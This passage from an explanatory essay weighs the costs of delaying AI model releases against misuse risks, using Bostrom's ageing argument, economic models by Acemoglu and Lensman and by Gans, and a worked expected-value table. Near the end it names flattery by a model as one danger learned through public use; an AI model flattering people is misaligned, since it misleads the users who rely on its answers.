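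Some readers also object that superintelligence isn't the only way to lengthen lives. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would change the calculation. If people could expect such treatments soon, they could wait decades for safer AI, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

### What a delay costs with today's models

Delaying a model like Fable 5 or Astra loses only the benefits it would have provided during the delay. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day doesn't apply, because neither model can end ageing. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

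Suppose, generously, that putting a model on general release would prevent one in every 10,000 deaths. That is 17 a day, or about 1,000 in two months. A two-month delay would then be justified if it prevented more than 1,000 expected deaths from misuse. It would do so if it lowered the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by slightly more than one percentage point.

A company might underestimate or overestimate the benefits lost by delaying a release. If a model starts something slow, such as the search for a drug, a month's delay may put back the finished treatment by a month, so every future patient loses a month of treatment. That loss is far greater than the benefit the model would have produced in its first month. But researchers lose very little if they can do the same work with an older model or a competitor's. A company could also avoid most of the loss by giving medical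 researchers limited access before the public release.

Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* argues that a pause delays benefits, so anyone who proposes one should have more than speculation to support it. But the article's own examples show that evidence of harm can come late. Thomas Midgley invented leaded petrol and Freon, a chemical used in refrigerators. Both were very useful, but after decades of use, governments banned leaded petrol for poisoning people and Freon for damaging the ozone layer. The bans couldn't undo the poisoning. If proof of harm appears only after wide use, requiring proof before a pause allows some of the harm to happen.

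### Why economic models disagree about speed

Economists have usually worried that firms adopt new technology too slowly. Gans (2024) points out that people who call for a pause on AI claim the opposite, that society is adopting it too fast. Economic models can support either view.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), makes the case for going slowly. It models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology that makes them more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best path in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. Going slowly matters most if industries can't easily give the technology up, because early adoption then locks in any harm.

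The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology can then do more damage if it goes wrong. And when most of the benefits lie in the future, society gives up relatively little by using less of the technology now.

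Without regulation, firms in this economic model don't adopt AI at the best speed, because other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough, since a mistake by a chatbot that recommends hotels does less damage than one by a system that controls a power grid. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists tentatively suggest a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries. For a developer, the equivalent would be to release a model for some uses before others.

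Gans reaches a different result by assuming that regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI. Slow adoption then also slows learning, so it can be better to adopt faster and find problems sooner. This argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology once a problem appears.

Suppose a new model has a 70% chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 a year, and a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does harm worth 30 a year. A year of full use before anyone knows whether it is safe is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. Once people know, they use the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 a year on average.

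The table gives the expected total over five years for three choices: releasing the model to everyone now; giving it to a tenth of users for a year, and then to everyone if it proves safe; and waiting a year, then releasing it unless it has been found dangerous. In every case, a year of use reveals whether the model is dangerous, and in some, a year of laboratory research does too.

| How people learn, and whether withdrawal works | Release now | Small trial first | Wait a year |
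|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use; withdrawing the model stops the harm | 26 | 27.8 | 19 |
| Only from use; the harm continues after withdrawal | −10 | 24.2 | −8 |
| Also from research; withdrawing the model stops the harm | 26 | 27.8 | 28 |
| Also from research; the harm continues after withdrawal | −10 | 24.2 | 28 |

The best choice depends on whether people can learn about the danger without using the model. If research can reveal it, waiting is best in both rows. If only use can reveal it, some form of release is best, because nobody learns anything during a year of waiting. The safe size of the first release then depends on whether the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model. Releasing to everyone is almost as good as a small trial if the harm stops, but it is the worst choice in the table if the harm continues, as it might with open weights.

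The earlier examples differ on the same assumption. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve mainly by driving on public roads, whereas Bostrom expects researchers to make an AGI safer while they keep it from the public. Each could be right about the technology they describe. A company deciding when to release a model has to ask, for each danger, whether the model will become safer mainly through public use or through work before release, because the answer differs between flattery and biological weapons.

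A small trial does well in every row, but only because the example assumes that a tenth of users is enough to reveal the danger. If the trial missed a rare harm, the company would release a dangerous model believing it was safe.
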